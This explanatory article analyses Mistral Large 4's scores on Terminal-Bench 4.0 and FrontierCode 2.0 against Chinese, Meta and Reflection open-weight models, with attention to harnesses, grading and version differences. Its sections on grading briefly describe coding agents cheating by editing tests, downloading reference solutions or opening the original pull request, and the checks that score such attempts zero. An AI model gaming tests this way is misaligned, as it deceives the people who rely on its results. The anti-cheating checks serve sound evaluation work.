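# How Mistral Large 4 Scores Against Chinese and Meta Open-Weight Models

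## What is Mistral Large 4, and which models is it compared with?

Mistral Large 4 is an open-weight large language model from Mistral, an AI company in Paris. Open-weight means that anyone can download the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and run it on their own hardware. Mistral Large 4 is at or near the top of the open-weight models in coding, with 41% on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 test and a narrow lead on the FrontierCode 2.0 test. It does less well on general ability. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their makers, ranks it eighth among open models.

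Its nickname, Le Chonk, began as a joke. In June 2026 users of X and Reddit made up a gigantic Mistral model called "Le Chaton Fat" and posted fake test results for it, in some versions with more than 30 trillion parameters. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral chose its own fat-cat name as a nod to the people who had been hoping for a very large model. (A chonk is internet slang for an exceptionally big cat.)

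### A trillion parameters, 49 billion at a time

Mistral says the model has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Mistral also lists a vision encoder of 1.6 billion parameters, which converts images into a form the language model can process. The model takes in text and images and writes text. Its context window, the amount it can take in at once, is one million tokens. Tokens are the units of text, often parts of words, that models read and write and that providers use for billing.

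The gap between 1.05 trillion and 49 billion parameters comes from a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary, "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Large 4 has 128 experts to choose from, and according to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), each token goes through four of them plus one shared expert that processes every token. The four may differ from one token to the next. The router learns which experts to pick during training, and nobody assigns the experts subjects such as French or Python.

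If the 128 experts are all the same size, the four that each token uses hold one thirty-second of the expert parameters. For 49 billion parameters to be active, the 128 experts must together hold about 1.03 trillion. That leaves about 17 billion for the parts that every token passes through, such as the shared expert and the attention layers that relate tokens to one another. Each token then uses roughly 32 billion parameters from its four experts and 17 billion from the common parts, together less than 5% of the model.

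Some accounts put the active parameters at 52 billion instead. Both figures describe the same model. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) explains that the higher figure includes the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers at the start, and the output layer, which turns numbers back into tokens at the end.

The design saves computation but not memory, because the router may select any expert at any moment, so all of them must stay loaded. According to KIberblick, the standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre GPUs and a compressed version needs four of the related GB300, so running either one means owning or renting data-centre hardware.

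Mistral's previous flagship, Large 3, had the same kind of design but was smaller. Mistral reports that it had 675 billion parameters in total, with 41 billion active. Large 4 has more than half again as many total parameters, but only about a fifth more active ones.

### Preview, further training and release

Mistral trained the model from scratch in its own data centres in Europe. Reports differ on how much hardware it used. Maier and KIberblick both count 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs, while Franzen gives 4,000, probably a rounded figure, and adds that training took roughly two months. *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* (Deutscher, 2026) also gives 3,800, but of units that each combine two GPUs with a central processor, which would double the number of GPUs. Mistral argues that the cluster is modest next to what the large American laboratories have,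 a claim it could make on any of these counts.

On 6 October 2026, Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4 through its API, which lets other people's programs send requests to a model on Mistral's servers. Mistral promised to release the weights at the end of the month. Franzen gave the planned date as 27 October, but the weights appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 29 October.

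The weights people downloaded that day differed from the preview's because Mistral had spent about three weeks in between on more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. According to Deutscher, Mistral built a system for this that can run tens of thousands of attempts, or rollouts, in parallel. Each rollout gives the model a task and some tools, such as a sandbox for running code or a search engine, and tests check the result. The rollouts produced 33 billion tokens a day, and Mistral used just under half of them for training.

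Scores changed a good deal between the preview of 6 October and the release of 29 October, so a figure for "Mistral Large 4" is hard to interpret without knowing which version it belongs to. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that early testers wanted more control over how long the model thinks, and that Mistral responded by adding low and medium reasoning modes to the existing high one. The low mode replaces a setting that turned reasoning off, and high remains the default.

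### What the licence allows

Mistral published the weights under the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, a modified version of the MIT licence. Anyone may use, modify, further train and redistribute the model, commercially or not, except that companies that sell access to models need a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. According to KIberblick's clause-by-clause analysis, this exception covers services where outside customers reach the model through an API or a hosted endpoint and have meaningful control over the inputs, the parameters or the training data. A firm needs no separate licence to run Large 4 for its own programmers or to sell software that uses the model in particular features, but a cloud company that rents out Large 4 by the token does need one. Products that let customers prompt very freely may or may not need one, because the licence does not define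 an exact boundary.

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the rival model Kimi K3, requires a separate agreement only when group revenue reaches $20 million, but it also requires very large products to credit the model in their interface. Mistral has no revenue threshold, so its exception applies even to small hosting companies, but it places no further conditions on ordinary products.

Deutscher's headline calls the model open-source, but "open-weight" is more accurate. Maier's reason is that the licence makes an exception for one line of business, which open source in the strict sense does not allow. Another reason is the training data. Large 3 came out under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such exception, but Liesenfeld (2025) still objected in the European Open Source AI Index that Mistral had not released the data, so outsiders could not properly test what the model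 can do or whether it complies with the rules. The 29 October release again consisted of weights, in a standard and a compressed version, with a detailed technical report to follow.

### How the tests work, and who runs them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Large 4's best coding results are on benchmarks that test coding agents, which are models that work through a software task in steps, running commands and editing files. To do this, a model needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, manages its context and controls when it stops.

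The same model can score differently in another harness, which had already complicated Mistral's comparisons at the preview. Mistral's chart for DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, listed a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, at 57%. Franzen found the same figure at Artificial Analysis, for a run that paired the model with the Codex harness. DeepSWE's own live leaderboard, which selects the best published configuration, showed a different score. Neither score is wrong, because they measure the model in different setups.

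Reasoning effort is another setting that affects scores. It controls how much a model thinks before it answers or acts, and raising it usually increases token use and cost. The names of the levels vary by maker. Large 4's highest level is "high", while Mistral plots Meta's model at a level called "xhigh". There is no reason to assume that levels with the same name involve the same amount of thinking.

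Most of the scores for Large 4 come from two outside organisations. One of them, Artificial Analysis, publishes several combined scores. Its Intelligence Index measures general ability, and version 5, dated 27 October 2026, uses nine evaluations. Its Coding Agent Index averages three benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, where an agent works at a command line. The eighth place comes from the Intelligence Index and the claims about coding come mostly from the Coding Agent Index, so they don't contradict each other.

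Cognition, the American company that makes the coding agent Devin, maintains a private benchmark called FrontierCode 2.0. It withholds test material so that nobody can train a model on it. FrontierCode assesses the quality of a code change from end to end, including whether a project's maintainer would accept it. Model makers also run benchmarks themselves. For example, Mistral measured the preview's Terminal-Bench score itself and says so in its chart.

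### The rivals

When Mistral released the weights, it compared Large 4 mainly with Chinese models: GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash from Z.ai, the Kimi models from Moonshot, MiMo-V2.6-Pro from Xiaomi, and V4.1 Flash from DeepSeek. Mistral's FrontierCode chart lists V4.1 Flash without a suffix, but its Terminal-Bench chart adds the suffix 1017, which marks an updated version, so the two results may not be for exactly the same model.

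Both American rivals were only two weeks old. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October, alongside *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Beam 1.0, which appears in Mistral's charts without its maker's name, is the first open model from Reflection AI, a start-up that FutureSearch puts at around 230 people. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that Reflection released Beam's weights a day after Meta's release and was betting more on low token use than on top scores. By the companies' own figures, neither model matched the best Chinese ones on an older version of Terminal-Bench. Beam's size in the table comes from EconoTimes' *Reflection AI Makes Beam Weights Available for Download to Developers* (2026).

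| Model | Maker | Country | Parameters (total / active) | Released | Weights public on 29 October 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 1.05 trillion / 49 billion | Preview 6 October 2026; weights 29 October | Yes, from that day |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | – | By 5 October 2026 | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Z.ai | China | – | By 29 October 2026 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | – | By 17 October 2026 | Yes |
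| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | China | – | 17 October 2026, going by its label | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | China | – | By 28 July 2026 | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | China | – | 23 October 2026 | No; 4 November |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | – | By 29 October 2026 | Yes |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | United States | 816 billion / 42 billion | 15 October 2026 | Yes |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection AI | United States | 501.3 billion / 23.4 billion | 16 October 2026 | Yes |

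A dash means that neither Mistral's charts nor the coverage of the release gives the size, and "by" means the model came out on or before that date. The "yes" in the last column for GLM-5.3 Flash and the 1017 update is based on Mistral treating both as open-weight models in its own comparisons.

Maier quotes Mistral's claim in the preview announcement that Large 4 was "significantly outperforming any open-weight model developed in the US or Europe", and remarks that it leaves out the strongest open models, the Chinese ones. Mistral also made the claim nine days before Muse Spark Open was released, so the claim did not cover Meta's current model.

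Kimi K3.1 Pro raises the opposite problem. Moonshot released it on 23 October, as The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, and KIberblick credits it with a far higher Terminal-Bench 4.0 score than Large 4's. On 29 October, though, only Moonshot had the weights, and Mistral could leave it out of a comparison of open-weight models. Six days later that was no longer so: the weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

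## How did it reach 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0?

The released version of Mistral Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the Coding Agent Index, one point above GLM-5.3 and well above the other open-weight models in Mistral's chart. The preview scored 28%, and Mistral attributes the rise to three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. Training probably explains much of it, but the harness may also matter a good deal. In the Intelligence Index, where Artificial Analysis uses a very plain harness, the same release scores 25% on the same benchmark. The published settings are not detailed enough to explain the 16-point difference.

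### What an agent has to do

Terminal-Bench, developed by the Laude Institute, Stanford and open-source contributors, tests agents on command-line work. Epoch AI describes each task as a folder containing a written instruction, a test script and a Docker environment, which is an isolated software environment with the files and programs the task needs. The harness sends the instruction to the model, which replies with a command. The harness runs the command and returns the output so the model can choose the next one, and this continues until the model stops or time runs out. The test script then checks the final state of the environment.

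Vals AI, a benchmarking company, reproduces a task from the older version 2.0. The agent must train a fastText model on Yelp reviews. FastText is a program that learns to sort texts into categories. The finished model must be smaller than 150 MB, reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on reviews the agent never sees, and be saved in a specified location.

An agent would probably start by looking at the data, converting it to fastText's format and training a first model. It would then check the file size and estimate the accuracy on reviews set aside for testing. The size and accuracy requirements conflict, because settings that help fastText distinguish more words and phrases also tend to make the file larger. The agent may have to train several models or compress one. The task gives no partial credit, so a model with an accuracy of 0.61 scores zero.

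The tasks have become much harder since then. For version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team collected 74 tasks from a wider range of fields, and agents now have to submit work such as database snapshots, machine-checkable proofs, sheet music and computer-aided design files. The pass rate of Anthropic's Fable 5 fell from 83.8% on version 2.1 to 33.8% on version 3.0, where the best model in the team's first results reached 34.4%.

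Agents may use the internet in these tasks but are instructed not to look for solutions there. They are also told the time limit. When an agent finishes, the system copies its output files into a separate container for grading, so the agent cannot easily tamper with the tests.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a repaired version of 3.0. The Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks: two that all the latest models solved every time, two that provoked refusals, two with public solutions, and two with quality or compatibility problems that it could not resolve. That left 66 tasks. The team also fixed 19 tasks with faulty instructions, environments or tests, and gave every task the same eight-hour time limit.

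It also reset the processor and memory allowances by running the tasks with plenty of resources and then choosing a level that no longer affected the scores. The method comes from Anthropic, which had argued that two agents with different resources and time limits "aren't taking the same test". With the new settings, the strongest models rarely run out of time, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or replies that exceed the output limit.

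Artificial Analysis runs each of the 66 tasks three times, for 198 attempts in all, and averages the results. Under its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, an attempt that ends in an error, a timeout or a blocked refusal scores zero. An AI judge also reads the full record of every passing attempt and sets the score to zero if the agent cheated, for example by editing the tests or downloading the reference solution. A score of 41% therefore means 81 or 82 successful attempts.

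### The scores in Mistral's chart

Mistral published these Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores with the weights on 29 October 2026, under the heading of the Coding Agent Index:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 (release) | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 31% |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 28%, marked "self-reported" |
| Kimi K3 | 21% |
| Muse Spark Open | 6% |
| Beam 1.0 | 3% |

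Large 4 passed between one and three more of the 198 attempts than GLM-5.3, too few to show that it is the better model. It passed about 20 more than DeepSeek's model. Muse Spark Open passed only about 12 attempts, and Beam 1.0 about 6. Breakdowns and refusals also count as zero, so scores that low may partly reflect problems other than a lack of skill.

The scores published today may differ from these. In November Artificial Analysis moved the Coding Agent Index to version 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks but corrects some of the tests, and regraded the saved output of earlier attempts with the corrected tests. Its *Coding Agent Benchmarks* page used version 4.1 by 24 November.

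Mistral also reports that the release uses 30% fewer output tokens on Terminal-Bench 4.0 than the preview did. Output tokens are everything the model writes, including its thinking. The release also passes more often, so if the token and pass-rate figures come from comparable runs, it writes slightly less than half as many tokens per passed attempt as the preview did.

### Did three weeks of training add 13 points?

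The 13-point gain is a fair measure of the training only if the same evaluator ran both versions in the same harness, and Mistral has given two different sources for the preview's score. Its 29 October chart marks the 28% as self-reported. Its 6 October announcement gives the score as 28.3% and, in a footnote, attributes the Terminal-Bench numbers to Artificial Analysis, which had measured them privately before the public launch of its harness.

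Both descriptions could be true if "self-reported" only means that Mistral published the number before Artificial Analysis did. The score gives this reading some support because it fits three attempts at each of 66 tasks, with 56 passes out of 198 attempts making 28.3%. One, two, four or five attempts per task can't produce that figure. Artificial Analysis normally makes three attempts per task, though Mistral could have done the same in its own run.

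If Artificial Analysis tested the preview, the comparison is reasonably good, because the Coding Agent Index used Terminal-Bench 4.0 from September until November and both runs therefore had the same tasks and tests. The harness may have changed, since the footnote in the October announcement implies that Artificial Analysis had not yet launched its new set-up. If Mistral ran the test itself, the harness, computing resources and reasoning effort could all have differed from those behind the 41%.

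If the preview's 28.3% came from a minimal harness like the one in the Intelligence Index, the release's comparable score would be 25%, and there would be no gain. That is unlikely, because the October footnote links the preview's score to the Coding Agent Index. A score for the preview in the Intelligence Index's harness would settle the question, but Mistral's announcements don't include one.

Training could plausibly produce a gain of this size, because the tasks in Mistral's reinforcement learning resemble those in Terminal-Bench. A model trained this way practices reading error messages, changing its approach and checking its work before it stops. It may also learn to reach the answer in fewer steps. Shorter replies could raise the score directly, because replies that exceed the output limit are among the most common remaining errors in version 4.0.

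The fall in output tokens fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because changing the harness can also greatly affect token use. Mistral hasn't published a test comparing the old and new weights in the same set-up. The most likely explanation is that training produced most of the 13 points and that changes in how the two versions were run contributed an unknown amount.

### Why the same release also has a score of 25%

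Artificial Analysis uses Terminal-Bench 4.0 in two indexes. The Coding Agent Index measures combinations of a model and a harness, while the Intelligence Index is meant to compare models, so it runs them all in the same harness. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis announced that it would replace that harness, Terminus 2, with mini-SWE-agent, which it called minimal and "model-agnostic". The change came in version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index as part of the move to version 5, so version 5 very probably uses mini-SWE-agent too.

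The number of tasks and attempts does not explain the gap between 41% and 25%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* also specifies 66 tasks with three attempts each, and the test suite still determines whether an attempt passes. The gap is about 32 of 198 attempts.

These are the known settings for Large 4's three scores:

| | Preview: 28.3% | Release: 41% | Release: 25% |
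|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Coding Agent Index, measured before publication | Coding Agent Index | Intelligence Index |
| Who ran it | Artificial Analysis, according to Mistral's October footnote; Mistral's later label is "self-reported" | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis |
| Harness | Not named | Not named | mini-SWE-agent, very probably |
| Reasoning effort | Not stated | Not stated; the model's default is high | Not stated; the model's default is high |
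| Time limit per task | 8 hours, if the run kept the benchmark's setting | 8 hours, if the run kept the benchmark's setting | 8 hours, if the run kept the benchmark's setting |

The most important detail missing from the table is the harness used to get the 41%. Neither Mistral's chart nor the Coding Agent Index methodology names it. It probably gives the model more help than mini-SWE-agent, which offers a single tool for running commands. Mini-SWE-agent also does not shorten long conversations, so an attempt ends when the history exceeds the model's context window. Full coding products such as Anthropic's Claude Code add separate tools for searching and editing files, give the model long instructions, and automatically condense the history.

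Large 4's one-million-token context window should rarely overflow, even over several hours of work. But a long, uncondensed history can make it harder for a model to find relevant information, so the lack of context management might hurt its performance even before the window is full.

Reasoning effort is another possible cause. If Artificial Analysis ran one version at high and the other at medium, some of the difference would come from thinking time. Artificial Analysis lists different reasoning settings as separate entries in the Coding Agent Index, and Mistral's token chart includes Large 4 at both medium and high. Its Terminal-Bench chart shows a single bar for the release and doesn't mark the level. High is the most likely setting for both runs because it is the default.

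### Can a harness alone make a 16-point difference?

Several studies published in 2026 kept the model fixed and changed the harness. Most of the score differences were much smaller than 16 points, but particular harnesses changed a few models' scores substantially.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) is the most careful comparison. Liu and Han ran seven models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash, in the Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode harnesses. For the main comparison, they split 492 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, into the 45 hardest and the other 447. They also repeated identical runs to see how much scores vary by chance.

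They ran four of the models on the larger set and made twelve comparisons, each between two harnesses on the same model. Eight of the comparisons ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. Scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, the most elaborate and the simplest of the three harnesses, differed by 0.2 points on average. On the 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness.

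That is evidence against mini-SWE-agent lowering scores in general, but two models were exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set, apparently because OpenCode did not continue replies that hit the output limit. On the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, over two runs each. That difference is close to Large 4's gap, and the lower score also came from mini-SWE-agent, but the estimate is rough because there were only 45 tasks.

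Results on terminal tasks are similar. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two Chinese models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a related benchmark from Alibaba. Each model ran once per task in each of three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Qwen passed 48% to 50% of the tasks depending on the harness, and MiniMax passed 38% to 46%.

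The largest gap was 8 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18. The same paper's breakdown of failures gives slightly different pass counts, which would make the largest gap 10 points. Token use varied far more, with OpenCode using around 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. So a 30% fall in Large 4's output tokens doesn't by itself show that the model, rather than its harness, became more efficient.

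*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested whether a model does better in its maker's harness than in a neutral one, deepagents, which is a question closer to the Coding Agent Index. Each set-up ran 80 private tasks twice. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero, although the 95% intervals included gaps of up to 10 points for Opus and 7 for GPT-5.5.

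Opus's average difference was small because two larger differences largely offset each other. In Anthropic's harness it did 9.0 points worse on 61 tasks from software repositories and 23.7 points better on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, and 19 tasks is a small sample, so the pattern needs another test. If it holds, a harness's effect depends on the type of task as well as the model, and small differences on bug fixes may not carry over to Terminal-Bench, which includes proofs, design files and databases.

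A harness can have a larger effect when it handles something badly. In the most extreme test, *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness with a context window of only 20,480 tokens. The improved configuration shortened old tool results as the window filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. It raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169 (25% to 43%).

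Those percentages closely resemble Large 4's two scores, but Large 4's context window is nearly 50 times as large. Lewis shows that context handling alone can produce such a gap when context space is limited, though it is much less clear that it would do so for Large 4.

A poor connection between harness and benchmark can lower a score even more. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter, the code that links it to the test, and 73.4% with a complete one. They also cite research in which some models fine-tuned on work recorded in a single harness lost as much as 29 points in another, while models without such training varied far less.

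The fine-tuning result offers a possible explanation for Large 4. If Mistral's reinforcement learning used tools similar to those in the harness that produced the 41%, the model may have become especially good at using them, and some of that improvement would disappear in mini-SWE-agent. Mistral has not said which harness it used in training, so this is a guess.

The evidence doesn't rule out a 16-point effect, but an effect that size would be unusually large. It would exceed every average difference in the controlled comparisons of complete harnesses, and slightly exceed the largest difference that Liu and Han found for a single model. Those comparisons may understate the effect on Terminal-Bench 4.0, because longer tasks leave more room for context management to matter. Vats and Golev stopped attempts after 15 minutes and Arjmandi after 20, compared with eight hours on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

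Chance probably plays some part too, since each score rests on only 66 tasks. The harness is the best-documented difference between the 41% and 25% runs and the most likely main cause, but this has not been confirmed. Confirming it would require running the released weights several times in each harness at the same reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis already publishes harness comparisons for two other models, GLM-5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna.

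*Position* (2026), a paper on the weaknesses of coding benchmarks, argues that coding benchmark scores depend on the harness and the environment as well as the model. It cites reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified varied by 4 to 10 points. Large 4 scored 41% in one unnamed coding harness and 25% when Artificial Analysis ran it in mini-SWE-agent. The 25% is the better figure for comparing it with other models that Artificial Analysis ran in mini-SWE-agent.

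### Scores above 41%

Other models have done much better on Terminal-Bench 4.0. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* page listed Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon followed with 65.2% at high reasoning effort, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 64.1% at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis ran all three tests itself. The entry for Kimi K3.1 Pro gives no effort level.

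Those scores almost certainly come from the Intelligence Index's set-up with mini-SWE-agent, since the page ranks models rather than combinations of a model and a harness, and the Coding Agent Index had already moved to version 4.1. Large 4's comparable score is therefore 25%, 42 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public six days after Large 4's. Even at 41%, Large 4 would be 26 points behind.

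## Did it lead the open models on FrontierCode 2.0?

Mistral Large 4 led narrowly in the chart Mistral published with the weights, scoring 19.7% to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 19.3%. Two days earlier, however, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported 28% for a newer version of the DeepSeek model on the same benchmark. Large 4 was probably behind that newer version, although the Artificial Analysis announcement doesn't mention Large 4.

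### What the tasks ask for

FrontierCode imitates code review in open-source development, where a contributor submits a change, called a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the project. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks about their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. Version 2.0 has 132 tasks.

The instructions are deliberately short. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), each prompt combines a brief task description with the project's general rules on testing, formatting and style. The agent has to infer the rest from the code, as a new contributor would.

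Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) contrasts this with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent must write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. That prompt lists the features the agent can leave out, describes the hidden tests and requires the result to be at least 5,000 times faster than the original. FrontierCode is difficult partly because the agent has to work out for itself what such a specification should contain.

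For version 2.0, Cognition took tasks from 55% more repositories and included more kinds of work, such as security patches and performance improvements. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. Cognition also put more emphasis on thoroughness. If the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

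The harder tasks in version 2.0 widened Claude Opus 5.5's lead over two open-weight models from about 10 points to more than 25. Opus fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 43.9% to 19.3% and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 17.7%.

### How a correct change can score zero

Every task has a rubric, a weighted list of checks. Lu and colleagues describe the types of check for the first version, and Cognition largely kept the method for 2.0:

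1. The grading software adds hidden tests to the repository and runs them to see whether the change solves the problem. Valid solutions can differ in details such as function names, so on complex tasks a language model first adapts the tests to the agent's code.
2. It runs the project's own build, formatting and style checks.
3. It runs the agent's new tests on the old, unrepaired code. They should fail there, because a test that passes on broken code doesn't detect the problem.
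4. It checks whether the agent changed only what it needed to, using limits on the files and the number of lines.
5. A language model acting as a judge reads the change and grades it on qualities such as readability and fit with the project's conventions.

The task's author marks some of these checks as blocking, meaning a maintainer would refuse a change that failed any of them. A change that fails even one blocking check scores zero. The other checks affect only how high a passing score is.

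In a hypothetical example, an online shop's software stores each order's time in UTC, and its sales report takes the date directly from that timestamp. An order from New York at 9 p.m. on Monday appears under Tuesday. The agent has to fix the report and add a test.

The agent converts each timestamp to New York time before taking the date. The report is now correct, and the change passes the hidden tests and the style checks. But the agent's own test uses an order from noon, which falls on the same date in New York and UTC, so the test would also have passed on the old, buggy code. If a meaningful test is a blocking requirement, the change scores zero, though the same fix would have passed with a 9 p.m. order in the test.

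Lu and colleagues describe a case from jsonschema, a C++ project. The agent had to write one function for printing warnings and use it throughout the code. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The rubric made consistent use of the function a blocking requirement, so Opus failed.

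It's debatable whether that deserves a zero. A human reviewer would probably leave a comment, and the contributor would fix the problem in a few minutes, but the grading that Lu and colleagues describe doesn't allow revisions.

Agents have internet access, so the last step is to check for cheating. A program scans the record of each attempt and gives a zero if the agent opened the original pull request or downloaded the project's own solution. In less clear cases, such as downloads from a copy of the repository, Claude Opus 5.5 reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent cheated.

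A change that passes every blocking check scores between 70% and 100%, according to Artificial Analysis, which uses Cognition's tests and rubrics. Large 4's score of 19.7% could therefore mean that it passed anywhere from about 26 of the 132 tasks (all with full marks) to about 37 (all at 70%). A model that passes 27 tasks with an average of 96% scores 19.6%, slightly more than one that passes 32 with an average of 80%. So Large 4 could have written fewer acceptable changes than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and still scored higher. Mistral's chart doesn't include pass rates.

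### Mistral's chart and Artificial Analysis' run

Three sets of scores came out within two days:

| Model | Cognition, 27 October | Mistral's chart, 29 October | Artificial Analysis, 27 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | – | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | – | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | – | – | 28% |
| Mistral Large 4 | – | 19.7% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 19.3% | – |
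| GLM-5.3 | – | 17.8% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 17.3% | – |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | – | 14.2% | – |
| Beam 1.0 | – | 2.9% | – |

The Cognition column comes from Cognition's comparison of versions 1.1 and 2.0, and the last column comes from the results Artificial Analysis discusses in its announcement. A dash means the model has no score there.

Mistral credits the benchmark to Cognition but doesn't say who ran Large 4 on it. It was probably Cognition, which keeps the tasks private and has offered its evaluation to all model makers. Mistral's 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also matches the figure Cognition published. But Kimi K3's score is 0.4 points lower in Mistral's chart than in Cognition's post. Mistral doesn't explain the difference, which is as large as Large 4's lead.

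The settings also differ, as far as the companies state them:

| | Mistral's chart | Artificial Analysis' run |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Probably Cognition | Artificial Analysis |
| Harness | Not stated | Stirrup, its own harness |
| Version of Large 4 | Release | No score in the announcement |
| Version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | No date given | 1017 |
| Reasoning effort | Not stated; Cognition's own table uses each model's best level | Maximum for DeepSeek and Opus |
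| Attempts per task | Not stated | Three |
| Highest open-weight score | Mistral Large 4, 19.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, 28% |

Even within Mistral's chart, the models may not all have used the same harness. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page lists Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin among the harnesses for that version, which varied by model. Cognition may have done the same for version 2.0.

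DeepSeek's model scored almost 9 points higher in Artificial Analysis' run than in Mistral's chart. A more generous set-up at Artificial Analysis is unlikely to explain the gap, because it should have raised other models' scores too, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored within a point of their results at Cognition. A difference in effort is also unlikely to explain it, because Cognition's 19.3% is for the DeepSeek model's best effort level.

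The remaining explanations are the DeepSeek update of 17 October and the harness. The update is the simpler one, and it would mean that Mistral compared Large 4 with an outdated version of the DeepSeek model. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score differed by 14 points between two harnesses in Liu and Han's tests on hard tasks, so Stirrup may suit it well. In that case, Large 4 might also do better in Stirrup.

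Artificial Analysis has since tested Large 4 on FrontierCode. Its *Mistral* page gives Intelligence Index scores for the preview and for the release at high and medium effort, and FrontierCode makes up 15% of that index. But the FrontierCode result can't be worked out from the overall score, which combines nine evaluations. The 48% that Mistral reports on the Coding Agent Index doesn't show Large 4's FrontierCode 2.0 result either, because Artificial Analysis used FrontierCode 1.1 in that index until November.

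Mistral's chart supports only the claim that Large 4 has the highest score of the six open-weight models shown, which don't include MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Muse Spark Open or the 1017 version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Artificial Analysis' run supports the claim that DeepSeek led the open models on 27 October. DeepSeek also led Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis already counted as open-weight although its weights weren't out yet.

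The run doesn't show how the final Large 4 compares, because Mistral released that model two days later. To match DeepSeek's 28%, Large 4 would have to score 8 points higher in Stirrup than in Mistral's chart. Neither Opus nor Astra gained nearly that much, so Large 4 was probably not the best open-weight model on FrontierCode 2.0 even on the day of its release.

### Do the grades match maintainers' judgments?

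Cognition's main argument for the criteria is that maintainers wrote them. Lu and colleagues also describe several rounds of checking. The task writer first tries to pass the task with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, which exposes gaps in the rubric. The writer then submits a valid solution that differs from the reference, and if it fails, the rubric is too rigid. The next check is whether the scores separate four solutions of different quality. An experienced reviewer and a Cognition researcher then review the result before Cognition accepts the task.

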